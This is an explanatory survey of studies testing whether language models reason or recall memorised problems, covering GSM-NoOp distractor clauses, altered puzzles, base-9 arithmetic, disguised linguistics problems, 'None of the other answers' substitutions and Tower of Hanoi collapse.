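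This is an extrapolation from one template, and it doesn't fit every model. For Llama3-8B, the estimated difference was less than a point. Gemma2-9B and Phi-3-medium both lost more than six points on the new instances, even though Mirzadeh and colleagues found them almost perfect at adding numbers of up to four digits.

It is also uncertain how many of the drops were real, because a score on 100 problems can easily be off by several points. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that most of the drops they tested were statistically significant, but they used a test that treats the score on the original problems as exact. They acknowledge that the drops are not significant under the test the critique recommends, which allows for error in both scores.

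Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models. Their analysis let each template have its own difficulty, so it compared each original with its own variants. Eight of the 20 models showed a significant change. With a 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about one, so the effect was real for some models but much less general than the 2024 paper implied. They also confirmed that the new problems contain larger numbers. Once they accounted for this, the effect was no longer significant for four of the eight. Those four may still have a real effect, since the data may be too limited to separate it from the effect of number size.

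To look for causes, Długosz and colleagues changed the format of the worked examples in the prompt. When phi-2 had to write a short Python program and leave the calculation to the computer, its drop disappeared, which points to arithmetic errors as the cause. The drop for gemma-2b disappeared when the examples began by listing the known quantities and the goal, so this model may have had trouble keeping track of what each number referred to. For gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, number size explained little of the drop, which the researchers attribute to patterns learned in training. They reach that conclusion by elimination and concede that extreme sensitivity to prompt format could produce the same results. All 20 models tested have fewer than 30 billion parameters and date from 2024 or earlier.

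### An irrelevant clause

The other half of the 2024 study produced much larger drops in accuracy. Mirzadeh and colleagues added a statement to each problem that seemed relevant but didn't affect the answer. They called the altered problems GSM-NoOp, after the programming term for an instruction that does nothing. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks double the number he picked on Friday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but o1-mini and Llama3-8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

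The table gives accuracy in percent on problems with new names and numbers, problems with an extra relevant clause, and problems with an extra irrelevant clause. A relevant clause might add a third price band to a question about the cost of a phone call.

| Model | New names and numbers | Relevant clause added | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.9 | 93.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 94.5 | 94.3 | 66.0 |
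| o1-preview | 92.7 | 95.4 | 77.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 82.1 | 64.8 | 22.4 |

The middle column is a control for problem length. GPT-4o lost only one point when the extra clause gave it more to work out, so length can't explain the 32 points it lost when the clause was irrelevant. Phi-3.5-mini already did much worse on the longer problems, so length may explain part of its drop.

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that models turn statements into operations without understanding them, for example by multiplying whenever a problem mentions a discount. The ambiguity objection offers a more charitable explanation of the models' errors. People seldom mention a fact for no reason, especially in a mathematics problem, so a reader may assume that the five small kiwis are mentioned because they shouldn't be counted. A model that makes this assumption has misinterpreted the questioner's intent, but its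 reasoning may be sound.

Some of the published examples give a model more reason than others to treat the added fact as relevant. In one problem, the question is how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" three of the loaves and two of the muffins. The word "if" ties the donation to the question, so a reader could reasonably expect it to change the answer. Both o1-mini and o1-preview left out the donated items and answered $39 instead of $60. In another problem, no sensible reading makes the added fact relevant. Liam buys school supplies at stated current prices, and the question is how much he should pay now, given that prices were 10% lower last year. The correct total is $291, but o1-preview took 10% off and answered $261.90, which is what he would have paid last year.

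Another experiment counts against the objection, at least for small models. Mirzadeh and colleagues replaced the eight worked examples in the prompt with eight GSM-NoOp problems whose solutions didn't use the irrelevant statement. A reader who was only unsure what the questioner wanted could have learned from these examples to ignore such statements. Llama3-8B did no better than with the original examples, and Phi-3 did slightly worse. So these two models were probably either distracted or unable to learn from the examples. The same may not be true of GPT-4o.

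### Repeating the test in 2026

A re-run in March 2026 tested the ambiguity objection with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released the GSM-NoOp problems, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new ones by adding a supposedly irrelevant clause to each of 1,000 GSM-Symbolic problems, and 945 of the results were usable. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each clause was truly irrelevant, ambiguous or relevant. It rated only 117 of the 945 (12%) as truly irrelevant.

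On the unfiltered problems, accuracy fell by about as much as in 2024. On the 117 that passed, it fell by 0 to 2 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from no drop. The re-run included the version of GPT-4o available when the original paper came out, so the difference in clauses, rather than later progress in models, must explain why its drop disappeared.

This is good evidence that ambiguous clauses caused much of the drop on the new problems, but weaker evidence about the original problems, which may have contained a different mix of clauses. The similar drop on the unfiltered clauses suggests that the two sets were alike, though different kinds of clauses could produce similar drops. The sample of 117 is too small to rule out a real loss of a few points, but a loss of 30 would have been easy to detect.

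The filter is a bigger concern. A second audit, by Claude Opus, kept 36% of the clauses instead of 12%. Agreement between the two auditors was κ = 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The drops were statistically indistinguishable from zero with either auditor's selection. But both auditors are language models, so a clause that tends to mislead language models may also mislead an auditor into labeling it ambiguous. The remaining clauses would then be the ones that models find easy, and we could learn little from a drop near zero.

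The filter may have removed real distractions along with ambiguous clauses. One rejected clause, that three of Qasim's baskets "were later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers", could change his score. But two others, that an item was on sale for €12 last month and that the same bags held 8 kg last season, have no bearing on a question about the present. They resemble the remark about last year's prices that misled o1-preview, which was the clearest mistake among the published examples.

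The clauses that passed still required some judgement. One offers a discount on purchases of 50 or more anchors when the customer is buying fewer, and another mentions unpaid days off in a month that the question doesn't cover. A model that turned every statement into an operation would have failed on these problems. All three models usually ignored the added clauses, which is evidence against the 2024 hypothesis in its general form. To find out how many of the rejected clauses were really ambiguous, the testers would need people to answer the problems without knowing which statement had been added.

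### How many sisters does Alice's brother have?

Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) found in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* that changing only the numbers in a much simpler problem could enormously affect how well models solved it. They first released the problem in May 2024 as "Alice in Wonderland". Alice has N brothers and M sisters, and the question is how many sisters her brother has. The answer is M + 1 because Alice is also his sister, but a solver who forgets to count her will answer M.

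The researchers made four variations with different numbers, none larger than 7, and tested each model on every variation at least 30 times. GPT-4 was right almost every time on one variation and almost never on another. It had 60 attempts at each, so chance would typically move a score by at most 6 or 7 percentage points, and the numbers must have mattered. Averaged over the variations, GPT-4o was right 59% of the time, Claude 3 Opus 51% and GPT-4 48%. Most other models scored below 40%, and several never got the answer right.

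Three control questions kept the sentence about Alice's family and changed only what came after it:

- "How many brothers does Alice's sister have?" The answer is N, with no calculation.
- "How many siblings does Alice have?" The answer is N + M.
- "How many girls are there in total?" The answer is M + 1, the same number as in the original problem.

Models that had failed the original problem did well on all three controls, and most of the variation in their results between different sets of numbers disappeared. So they could read the sentence, add small numbers, and work out from the word "she" that Alice is a girl, but they could not reliably take the brother's point of view and count Alice among his sisters. The controls don't explain why their success at this depended on the numbers. Nezhurina and her co-authors infer that the models failed to recognise the same structure in each variation.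 Four sets of numbers are too few to show which features of the numbers mattered.

The ambiguity objection is weak here. Whether the siblings all have the same parents is equally unclear in every variation, so this can't explain why a model answers one correctly and another incorrectly. Comparing instances of a single template therefore avoids a problem that affects comparisons between questions with and without an extra clause.

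Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, almost always solved the original problem and a version with Bob in place of Alice. Its accuracy fell sharply on a closely related problem that mentions both Alice and Bob, which Nezhurina and colleagues had not yet published. They suspect that the original problem had leaked into the model's training data. They reproduced the pattern by training Llama 3.1 8B on instances of the original problem, which shows that leakage can cause it but not that it did in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That model came out only about a month after the original problem, which left little time for the problem to enter its training data.

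The researchers tested reasoning models on newer versions of the puzzle, including one about male and female friends instead of siblings. Reasoning models with about 32 billion parameters mostly averaged between 30% and 60% across these versions, while much larger models without reasoning training stayed below 20%. But the results still depended on the numbers in the puzzle. DeepSeek-R1 scored 97% on a set of school competition problems and 59% on the puzzle about friends. One model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions solved 73% of the problems from a harder competition, the 2024 AIME, but only 0.3% of the puzzles about friends.

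OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini averaged above 70%, and their scores varied little when the numbers changed. Nezhurina and colleagues caution that these two models may have seen the puzzles in training. That is possible, but if we attribute every success to leakage and every failure to a lack of reasoning, no result could count in a model's favour. The two models' steadier scores leave open the possibility that better training had largely removed the fault by early 2025.

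### A red herring in an economics exam

School problems are now easy for the best models, so testing recent models on harder problems is more informative. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) gave 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems to 38 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each problem also had a version with a red herring, a passage, typically 37 words long, that looked relevant but was not needed for the solution. The models answered each version five times with a request to explain and five times without, for 45,600 planned responses.

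The red herring lowered accuracy by 12.3 points, from 58.7%. Of the 38 models, 37 did worse, and the most affected lost 27.3 points. Asking the models for an explanation raised accuracy by about 6 points but did not reduce the drop caused by the red herring.

Akimitsu concludes that reasoning ability gives no protection. Accuracy fell from 66.5% to 55.1% for the 17 models that reason by default, and from 44.3% to 30.4% for the five with no reasoning mode. The difference between these losses, 11.4 and 13.9 points, is not statistically significant. But the models that reason started with more right answers and lost 17% of them, compared with 31% for the models with no reasoning mode. By this measure, reasoning may have helped, although the two groups also differ in many other ways.

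Akimitsu's experiment has some advantages over GSM-NoOp. Each problem has a single correct answer and a full worked solution, and each serves as its own control. Two judge models agreed on 97.6% of the answers they both graded. But they graded against Akimitsu's answer key, which is reliable only if the added passages don't change the problems. If a passage did change a problem, or made a different reading reasonable, both judges would mark the reasonable answer as wrong. Akimitsu decided which passages were irrelevant. The problems are private to keep them out of training data, but other researchers can request them.

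The result could arise even if most of the passages were sound. A loss of 12.3 points from 58.7% is about a fifth of the correct answers. The average loss would be about the same if a fifth of the passages were ambiguous enough to mislead every model that would otherwise have been right, and the rest were harmless. A fifth is a reasonable guess, since the more lenient auditor in the 2026 re-run rejected 64% of the clauses.

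The losses also seem to have been very uneven. Akimitsu gives a standard error of 2.6 points when the analysis treats the 60 problems as the independent units. That implies the loss had a standard deviation of about 2.6 × √60, or 20 points, across problems, so some passages caused large losses while others caused little or none. Either ambiguity or especially strong distraction in a minority of the passages would produce this pattern. Until economists who haven't seen the answer key check the passages that caused the largest losses, the experiment doesn't answer the ambiguity objection.

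### What a drop can mean

Wrong answers can help separate the possible causes of a drop. In the problem about Maria, the correct answer is 90. A model that recalls the original problem would give 14, a slip in the addition might give 80 or 100, and adding all the numbers in the problem would give 244. An accuracy score counts these errors as the same, so testers should report how often each one occurs. They can also let the model use a calculator. If the drop then disappears, as it did for phi-2, the model was probably choosing the right calculations but making arithmetic mistakes.

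It is harder to tell whether a model was distracted or reasonably interpreted an odd question, because both lead to 185 kiwis. A tester could keep the number and its place in the sentence but change the fact, so that Oliver picks five of Sunday's kiwis before breakfast. A reader would still count those five. If the model subtracts them anyway, it is reacting to the number itself. If it subtracts five only when the kiwis are described as small, it is reacting to the clause's meaning, and may have assumed that the questioner wanted the small ones left out.

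The tester could then keep the detail about the small kiwis and add that Oliver counts fruit of every size. If the model now answers 190, the original wording was probably the problem, though the added sentence also makes the problem easier, because deciding which facts matter is part of solving it. If the model still answers 185, the mistake can't be blamed on ambiguity.

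## Changing a familiar problem so that recall fails

Besides changing the numbers, testers can edit a well-known problem so that its usual method also fails, or change rules that people normally take for granted. A model that recalls the familiar version is again likely to give the old answer, but there is no particular reason to expect that mistake from a model that reasons and struggles with the new problem.

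A model's wrong answers to an edited problem can be better evidence than its drop in accuracy. Suppose the answer to the original problem makes up half the errors of a model that recalls, but only 2% of the errors of a model that reasons and sometimes makes mistakes. An error that repeats the original answer then favours recall by 25 to 1. A fall in accuracy from 90% to 70% favours neither explanation until we know how much harder the edited problem is.

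### Adding in base 9

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tested four language models on 11 tasks under both the usual rules and unusual ones. Under the unusual rules, the models had to judge chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped, run Python programs in which list positions start from 1 instead of 0, and add two-digit numbers in bases other than 10. The general procedure is the same under either set of rules, so a model that had learned it should do about equally well with both.

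In base 9, the digits run from 0 to 8, and 10 stands for nine. To add 58 and 67, we first add 8 and 7, which makes fifteen, or nine plus six, so we write 6 and carry 1. Then 5 + 6 + 1 makes twelve, or nine plus three, so we write 3, carry 1 and get 136. Someone who adds in base 10 out of habit gets 125, which is wrong in two digits, so an ordinary slip would seldom produce it. About a quarter of all two-digit sums in base 9 can't be used to detect this habit because neither column reaches nine and the answer is the same in both bases. For example, 23 + 14 is 37 in either base.

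The table shows the results for GPT-4, the strongest of the four models, in percent.

| | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums, no written steps | 82.3 | 23.4 | 100.0 | 38.4 | 63.0 |
| Sums, written steps | 60.2 | 38.6 | 98.2 | 56.5 | 74.0 |
| Sums, written steps and 16 examples | 99.9 | 88.4 | 99.9 | 86.9 | 88.7 |
| Naming the next number | 98.0 | 90.0 | 100.0 | 91.0 | 100.0 |

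The last row is a check that GPT-4 understood the rule. It had to give the next number, such as 30 after 28 in base 9. Some of these questions need no carrying, so GPT-4 could also get them right by counting in base 10. But even if half of the questions needed no carrying, GPT-4 must have got at least 80% of the others right, so misunderstanding the base can't explain why it missed more than 60% of the sums.

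A more serious objection, which Wu and colleagues acknowledge, is that addition may be harder in base 9 than in base 10 because the answers tend to have more digits. But GPT-4 did much better in base 8 than in base 9, even though base-8 answers tend to be longer still. Base 8 is common in computing, so familiarity probably mattered more than length. Worked examples also helped a great deal, which suggests that GPT-4 could do most of the base-9 sums once it had seen how.

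These accuracy scores don't show how many of the wrong answers were base-10 sums. Wu and colleagues also found that the models that did better under the usual rules generally did better under the unusual ones. They concluded that a model can both reason and recite, to different degrees on different tasks.

### Edits that break the usual method

*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) counted how often models gave the original problem's answer to a changed problem. Twelve doctoral students edited 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a set of school competition problems, in two ways. The usual method still worked after a simple edit but not after a hard one. The students changed as little text as possible, and every edit changed the answer.

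In one original problem, three people are picked at random from ten at a round table, and the task is to find the probability that they are sitting in consecutive seats. There are 120 possible groups and 10 of them are consecutive, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three give presentations one after another, and the second presenter must be sitting next to both the first and the third. The three must still be in consecutive seats, but the one in the middle must also present second, which happens a third of the time, so the answer is 1/36. A model that only repeats the original solution will answer 1/12.

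The table shows accuracy in percent for five of the 18 models, and how many of their wrong answers to the hard versions matched the old answer.

| Model | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit | Old answers among errors on hard edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 | 9 of 60 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 | 10 of 61 |
| o1-preview | 87.8 | 87.8 | 72.4 | 5 of 77 |
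| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 | 14 of 169 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 | 13 of 171 |

The hard versions were designed to be harder, so the drops in accuracy alone are weak evidence of recall. Wrong answers that match the original problem's answer are more informative, but there are few of them. o1-mini made 16 errors on the originals and 60 on the hard versions. Even if recall caused all nine of its matches, it would account for only about a fifth of the 44 extra errors. The proportion for GPT-4o is similar.

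Counting how often a model repeats the original answer can miss some recall, because the model may reuse part of the old solution and still give a different answer. One original problem asks for all the integers that satisfy an equation, and its hard version asks for only the smallest. In 5 of 20 attempts at the hard version, o1-mini gave both 10 and 13, when the answer was 10. Huang and colleagues inspected 20 errors by hand and estimated that memorisation caused 40% of them for o1-mini and 25% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With so few cases, the true figure for o1-mini could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 60%.

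The count can also include errors unrelated to memory. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 1/12 for the round table after reasoning that all three people must sit together and overlooking who presents second. A student who had never seen the original could make the same mistake. Huang and colleagues found only one case, from the small model Gemma-2-9b, in which a model gave the same full response to the edited problem as to the original. They concluded that models were mostly ignoring or misunderstanding the changed conditions, not reciting a stored text.

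In another experiment, Huang and colleagues put the original problem and its solution in the prompt. A model that copied the nearest familiar solution should do worse when given the original. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on the hard versions rose from 39% to 49%, compared with 41% when the example was a different problem on the same subject. o1-mini's score didn't change, because 24 answers went from right to wrong and 24 from wrong to right. They attribute the 24 new errors to the misleading example. Some would probably have happened anyway, since o1-mini's answers to the same problem vary from one attempt to the next.

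### Puzzles that become easier

If the edited problem is easier than the original, difficulty can't explain why a model fails it. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) took 97 well-known logic puzzles and removed what made each one hard, while keeping the text similar. A similar edit would be to ask how a farmer and a goat can cross a river in a boat that holds them both. A model whose plan also includes a wolf and a cabbage has recalled the famous version. Every model in the study did much better on the original puzzles than on the trivial ones.

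The researchers also rewrote 64 of the trivial puzzles in a new setting with the same logic. If a model solves the rewritten version but fails the one that resembles the famous puzzle, it can do the reasoning, and the familiar wording must have caused the failure. They then checked the solutions and separated wrong answers that followed the original puzzle's solution almost exactly from other errors. This design comes closest to isolating recall, because it rules out difficulty as the cause and looks for the particular mistake that recall would produce.

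In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) made 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles. In one classic, a dog crosses a river without a bridge and without getting wet, because the river is frozen. The variant takes place on a hot day in heavy rain, and the question is how the dog crossed without getting its fur wet. In a follow-up version, the model has to choose which is more likely, that the river is frozen or that the dog is bald. The heat rules out ice, so a model that still answers that the river is frozen has probably recalled the classic.

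The models scored almost perfectly on the classic puzzles. On the variants, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 60%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58%, Claude Sonnet 4 54% and GPT-4o 30%. The researchers reworded a puzzle whenever a model gave a logically valid answer they hadn't intended, which should have removed some of the ambiguity. But the bald dog puzzle shows that a variant can take more imagination to solve than the original, so not all of these edits made the problem easier.

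Mukhopadhyay and colleagues say that most errors were either over-elaboration or "phantom recall", their name for reproducing a stock solution that no longer fits. Their detailed analysis doesn't measure the share of each. It sorts individual steps into categories such as "deductive failure" and "unsupported assumption", which could apply equally to a recalled solution and a fresh mistake. Puzzlingly, Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, got half the variants right, well ahead of GPT-4o. It may have memorized fewer of the classic problems, but the paper doesn't test this.

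*The Riddle Riddle* found even larger drops among 2026 models on riddles with the trick removed. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 98.8% of the real riddles correctly but only 30.1% of the plain versions. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 answered fewer of the riddles correctly (81.3%) but twice as many of the plain versions (61.6%). Opus 4.6 looked for an inventive answer to 78% of the plain questions, GPT-5.4 to 68% and Haiku 4.5 to 37%. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the exception and mostly took the plain questions literally.

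These errors are a looser kind of recall, in which the models gave the kind of answer riddles usually have, not necessarily the answer to a particular riddle. The ambiguity objection applies here too, since someone who phrases a question as a riddle usually wants a clever answer. The test does show that leading models still had such habits in the first half of 2026. Developers have since released stronger models, which may score differently.

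### Familiar languages in unfamiliar spelling

In *LINGOLY-TOO*, Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2026) disguised what each problem was about but kept its solution the same. They used 82 problems from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, in which school students work out the rules of an unfamiliar language from a few translated examples. A model that already knows the language can skip that work, so the researchers replaced the language's letters with others throughout each problem, making up to six disguised versions of each.

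Replacing letters at random would have made some problems unsolvable. For example, the Turkish ending that means "without" is *-siz* after e or i, *-suz* after o or u, *-süz* after ö or ü, and *-sız* after a or ı. A solver can discover this rule because the vowels pair up, so the disguise has to keep each pair together. Experts wrote such restrictions for every problem. Two International Linguistics Olympiad medallists then checked a sample of the disguised problems and confirmed that the same steps still solved them.

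The best of the 15 model versions tested scored about 59% on the originals and at most 48% on the disguised versions. GPT-5 scored highest on the disguised problems. When Khouja and colleagues counted only each model's worst result across the versions of a problem, GPT-5's score fell to 29%. Some of this further drop would occur by chance, as with any score that takes the worst of several attempts.

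Several results suggest that the models were using knowledge of the languages. Scores fell by almost 60 percentage points on problems in Japanese, Finnish and Italian, which have far more text online than most Olympiad languages. After the researchers removed the information needed to solve the problems, GPT-4o still answered 8% of the original questions correctly, compared with 2% of the disguised ones. In one case it answered by translating an English sentence into Welsh. Memory of the published answers was probably not the main cause, because scores fell by a similar amount on five new problems that the organisers had not yet put online.

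A model can legitimately translate from knowledge of Welsh, but doing so doesn't show whether it can infer grammar from examples. Disguising the spelling separates these two abilities. The scoring treats all wrong answers alike, so it doesn't show how often models gave an answer in its original spelling, which would be the sign of recall.

Khouja and colleagues tested the difficulty objection by giving 172 people either the original or a disguised version of one of six easier problems. People scored 5.7 points lower on the disguised versions, presumably because the words looked strange. On the same six problems, models lost an average of 8.6 points, but reasoning models lost only 5.8. The strange wording could therefore explain the entire drop for reasoning models on these easier problems. It is less likely to explain the larger losses on the full set, although nobody measured how people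 do on the harder problems.

Disguised words also break into less familiar tokens, and this, rather than weak reasoning, might lower a language model's score. To test this, the researchers gave one model, Aya-23-35B, the words letter by letter. If the usual tokens were the cause, its score on disguised problems should have risen, but it fell from 5.0% to 3.5%. This evidence is weak because the model could solve very few of the problems in any form.

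### "None of the other answers"

Multiple-choice questions allow a much simpler edit. In *None of the Others*, Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025) replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers", which then became correct. A model can no longer pick the right option by associating its wording with the question. They tested 16 models on 13,346 questions from MMLU, a benchmark of academic and professional subjects, and on 950 questions from private Spanish university entrance exams.

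Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, made the same change to questions from MedQA, a medical benchmark. Unlike Sánchez Salido and her co-authors, they asked six models to reason step by step. The table shows accuracy in percent for the models that appear in both studies. The MMLU figures for DeepSeek-R1 are for a smaller version with 70 billion parameters.

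| Model | MMLU, original | MMLU, changed | MedQA, original | MedQA, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72 | 60 | 93 | 84 |
| o3-mini | 89 | 65 | 96 | 79 |
| GPT-4o | 84 | 58 | 85 | 49 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86 | 40 | 88 | 62 |

Both studies interpret the drops as a sign of recall or pattern matching. But neither can count errors that match the old answer, because the edit removes that answer from the list. Their only evidence is the drop in accuracy, so their interpretation depends heavily on whether the new option is harder to choose.

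Replacing the correct option with "None of the above" probably makes a question harder, even for a model that reasons. A model can answer the original question by finding one option better than the rest, but to answer the changed one, it has to be confident that every other option is wrong. Suppose a reasoner correctly rejects each wrong option 90% of the time. If its errors are independent, it will reject all three only 0.9³, or 73%, of the time, even if it was nearly perfect on the original questions. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) proposes that models do choose by comparing options. Apart from two versions of GPT-4o, the models in that study never got more than 48.5% of the changed questions right, even after seeing examples in which "None of the above" was correct.

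Some models also avoid the new option, "none of the others". GPT-3.5 scored 9% on the changed MMLU questions, whereas a model that had merely lost its remembered answer would score about 25% by guessing among the four options. Sánchez Salido and colleagues suggest that such models have learned from real exams that "none of the others" is seldom right. That would be a shortcut based on a cue in the options rather than on memory of the question.

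For some questions, the substitution isn't fair. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025) gives the example of choosing the right size of cannula, a thin tube that goes into a vein. If the best size is missing, the next size becomes the sensible choice. Bedi and colleagues had a clinician check 100 changed questions and kept only the 68 for which the new option was clearly correct. For MMLU, Sánchez Salido and colleagues used an automatic filter to remove questions with options that would clash with the new one, such as "All of the above". Such a filter wouldn't catch the cannula question, so some of the MMLU drop may come from questions with no clearly correct option.

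The clinician's check makes the medical results more convincing, but 68 questions is a small sample. DeepSeek-R1's 9-point loss amounts to six questions, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 19 points. Bedi and colleagues also didn't compare the models with people, so we don't know how many points a good doctor would lose.

Reasoning models lost the least in both studies, but this may reflect a bias toward "None of the above" rather than more reasoning. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) included that option in every question but made it correct only 25% of the time. Reasoning models chose it 56% of the time and other models 30%. The reasoning models' chains of thought often included the possibility that the question was a trick. Treating questions as possible tricks would raise a model's score in a test where "None of the above" is always correct. The bias may not affect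 every reasoning model, since one analysis in the paper found that a model seldom chose the option when a listed answer was right.

Sánchez Salido and colleagues also looked for signs of recall by comparing questions that models were more or less likely to have seen. On average, models lost 57% of their original score on MMLU and 50% on the private exams. The larger loss on MMLU fits recall, but the two sets also differ in subject and difficulty. The researchers expected larger losses in a question's original language than in translation, and reported finding them. However, their average losses were slightly smaller in the original language for both sets, at 56.9% against 58.4% for MMLU and 49.8% against 50.2% for the private exams. Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2026) call the differences between languages minimal in *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning*, where they describe the version published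 in the journal *IEEE Access*.

A tester could also ask each question without any options first. The correct answer to one of the medical questions, for example, is "reassurance." If a model gives that answer without options but picks a wrong treatment when "None of the other answers" replaces "reassurance" in the list, it could recall the answer but had trouble with the new option. If it can't produce the answer without seeing it, its original success depended on the list. The tester should also include questions for which "None of the other answers" is wrong, so that a model can't score well by choosing it every time.

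## Longer, newer and unsolved problems

An edited puzzle still resembles one that a model may have seen in training. Testers can move further from the training data by using problems that are longer than usual, written after training ended, or still unsolved.

### The Tower of Hanoi

In the Tower of Hanoi, a stack of disks sits on one of three pegs, with the largest disk at the bottom. The player has to move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. *SmartPlay* (2023), a benchmark made of games, describes the standard method. To move n disks, first move the top n − 1 to the spare peg, then move the largest disk to the target peg, and finally move the other n − 1 on top of it. If M(n) is the number of moves, then

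M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1.

One disk takes 1 move, two take 3, three take 7, and n take 2ⁿ − 1. No solution is shorter, because the largest disk can't move until all the others are on the spare peg.

In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the solution but leaves the rules and the method unchanged. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) used the puzzle to test reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, with a program checking every move. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with five disks. The models began to fail at seven or eight, and with a few more disks their accuracy fell to about zero. Near that point they also wrote less before answering, although they were well below their output limit. Accuracy also collapsed in three other kinds of puzzle, and the researchers concluded that the models'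 reasoning did not generalise beyond a certain level of complexity.

Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the experiment in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply drafted mostly by the model Claude Opus. One objection was that a long solution may not fit in the model's output. The table uses Lawsen's estimate of 10 tokens per move. The last column gives the chance of a perfect solution if a solver gets each move right 99.8% of the time.

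| Disks | Moves | Tokens | Chance of no mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 94% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 13% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 0.03% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | almost 0 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 could write up to 64,000 tokens. That is too few to list every move for 13 disks, but the limit doesn't explain failures with eight. Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that the models chose to stop early. In someone else's replication, a model had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". But in a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues report that the first wrong move in eight-disk puzzles came at around move 40 of 255. Stopping early would leave the list unfinished, so it doesn't explain a wrong move.

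### Slips, or no method?

The models may have had the right method but made occasional slips, and a single slip spoils the whole solution. *BeyondBench* (2025) describes how Qwen3-4B, a small model, failed a seven-disk puzzle that takes 127 moves. The model went wrong at move 23, continued with invalid moves, and after move 63 output a statement that all the disks had reached the target.

*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this explanation by giving models a rule that tells them which disk to move. The rule is to write the move number in binary and find the rightmost 1. Move 6 is 110, and its rightmost 1 is in the second place from the right, so the second-smallest disk moves. The researchers also labelled the disks in a random order so that a memorised list of moves would be wrong. Accuracy still collapsed on long lists, and the curve matched what they expected from small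 random errors adding up.

A constant error rate can't be the whole explanation, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's moves evidently became less reliable as the puzzle grew. A solver that gets 99.8% of its moves right would be nearly perfect with five disks, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet was. With ten disks, the same solver would make a mistake in the first 100 moves only 18% of the time, but Shojaee and colleagues found that failures with about ten disks typically came that early. With 12 disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed before move 50.

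One possible reason is that the models stopped keeping a record. Lawsen notes that on large puzzles they went straight to the list of moves without writing out where the disks were. Liang and colleagues' model also did worse on long chains of operations when it couldn't keep a full record. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, giving it the current position each time. It still failed at around eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they had trouble with as few as four disks, and mostly moved disks back and forth without breaking any rules.

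This is better evidence for the Apple researchers' conclusion than their own experiment, because the output limit no longer applies and the model has much less to keep track of. A solver that could apply the method from any position would not go in circles. But the evidence comes from only ten attempts per puzzle size with one 2025 model.

Lawsen also asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for a short program that prints the solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded, although Lawsen ran only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are probably in the training data. This objection is fair because the puzzle is a standard exercise in programming courses, so the models could have recalled the answer.

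When Shojaee and colleagues put the method in the prompt, accuracy still collapsed at about the same number of disks. That would be expected if the models already knew the method. But the result was the same for Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle about swapping two rows of pieces. So the models had trouble carrying out a method, whether or not they could have found it themselves.

Later work suggests that better error correction can overcome the problem of length. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes MAKER, a system built from language models that completed more than a million steps without a mistake, about as many as the Tower of Hanoi requires with twenty disks. Such a system can catch errors that one model would leave in its answer, so its success doesn't show that a single model could solve the puzzle in one go. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced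 Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5 Pro, on nine kinds of puzzle and still attributes the collapse on the Tower of Hanoi to models losing track of the disks.

### An impossible river crossing

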